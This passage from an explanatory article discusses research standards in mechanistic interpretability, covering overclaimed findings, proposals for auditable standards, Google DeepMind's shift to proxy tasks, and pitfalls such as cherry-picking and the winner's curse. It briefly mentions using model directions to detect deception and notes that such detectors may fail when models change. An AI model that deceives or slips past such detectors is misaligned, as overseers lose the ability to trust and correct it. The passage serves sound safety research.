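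Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 47 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on how they counted conventional phrases, a reader could take the wording to mean more than the method supports. A typical example is a paper that patches activations and then describes "the circuit". Language models labelled the claims and agreed with one another only moderately. The scheme also counted "encodes" and "represents" as strong claims, although many researchers use these words loosely. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the figure as the share of findings that are wrong.

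### How strict should the standards be?

Researchers disagree about how much of this a young field should require. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues for agreed standards for checking studies. In its example, two peer-reviewed papers reached contradictory conclusions about how a network produced the same behaviour. A third paper later found that both were partly right but not comparable, because they used different methods. A hospital or regulator that had relied on either paper would have had no way to know this. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues list cherry-picking as a common pitfall and recommend testing on random or complete sets of data and reporting the failures.

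Lan and colleagues also accept the main argument on the other side, that it was good for interpretability to start without fixed rules because nobody yet knew which experiments were worth doing. They want any guidelines to be minimal and open to revision. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a team at Google DeepMind, argues more strongly for exploration, saying that nobody could have planned the most important breakthroughs in science around their expected uses, and gives Newton and Darwin as examples.

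This is a good reason to explore freely, which the safeguards allow as long as researchers don't present what they find as a test.

The post itself suggests judging interpretability by whether it is useful instead. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the problems it ultimately wants to solve. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the same change, Nanda stresses that these tasks give empirical feedback. If a direction helps to detect deception, for example, it may not matter whether 45,543 other explanations fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable for anyone who only wants to predict or control a model.

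A useful result must also hold on new cases. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task is informative only if it depends on something also present in the real task. They cite probes built on SAE features that failed when the data changed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a benchmark of usefulness also needs null controls and estimates of uncertainty. The winner's curse also applies, for example, when a researcher tries all 27 directions as detectors and reports only the best score.

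If researchers judge a mechanistic claim by its usefulness, then, they don't need a unique explanation, but they still need to select concept pairs fairly. This standard also has a drawback for safety, because a detector that works for unknown reasons may stop working when the model or its users change, and a researcher who doesn't know the mechanism will find it hard to predict when that will happen.
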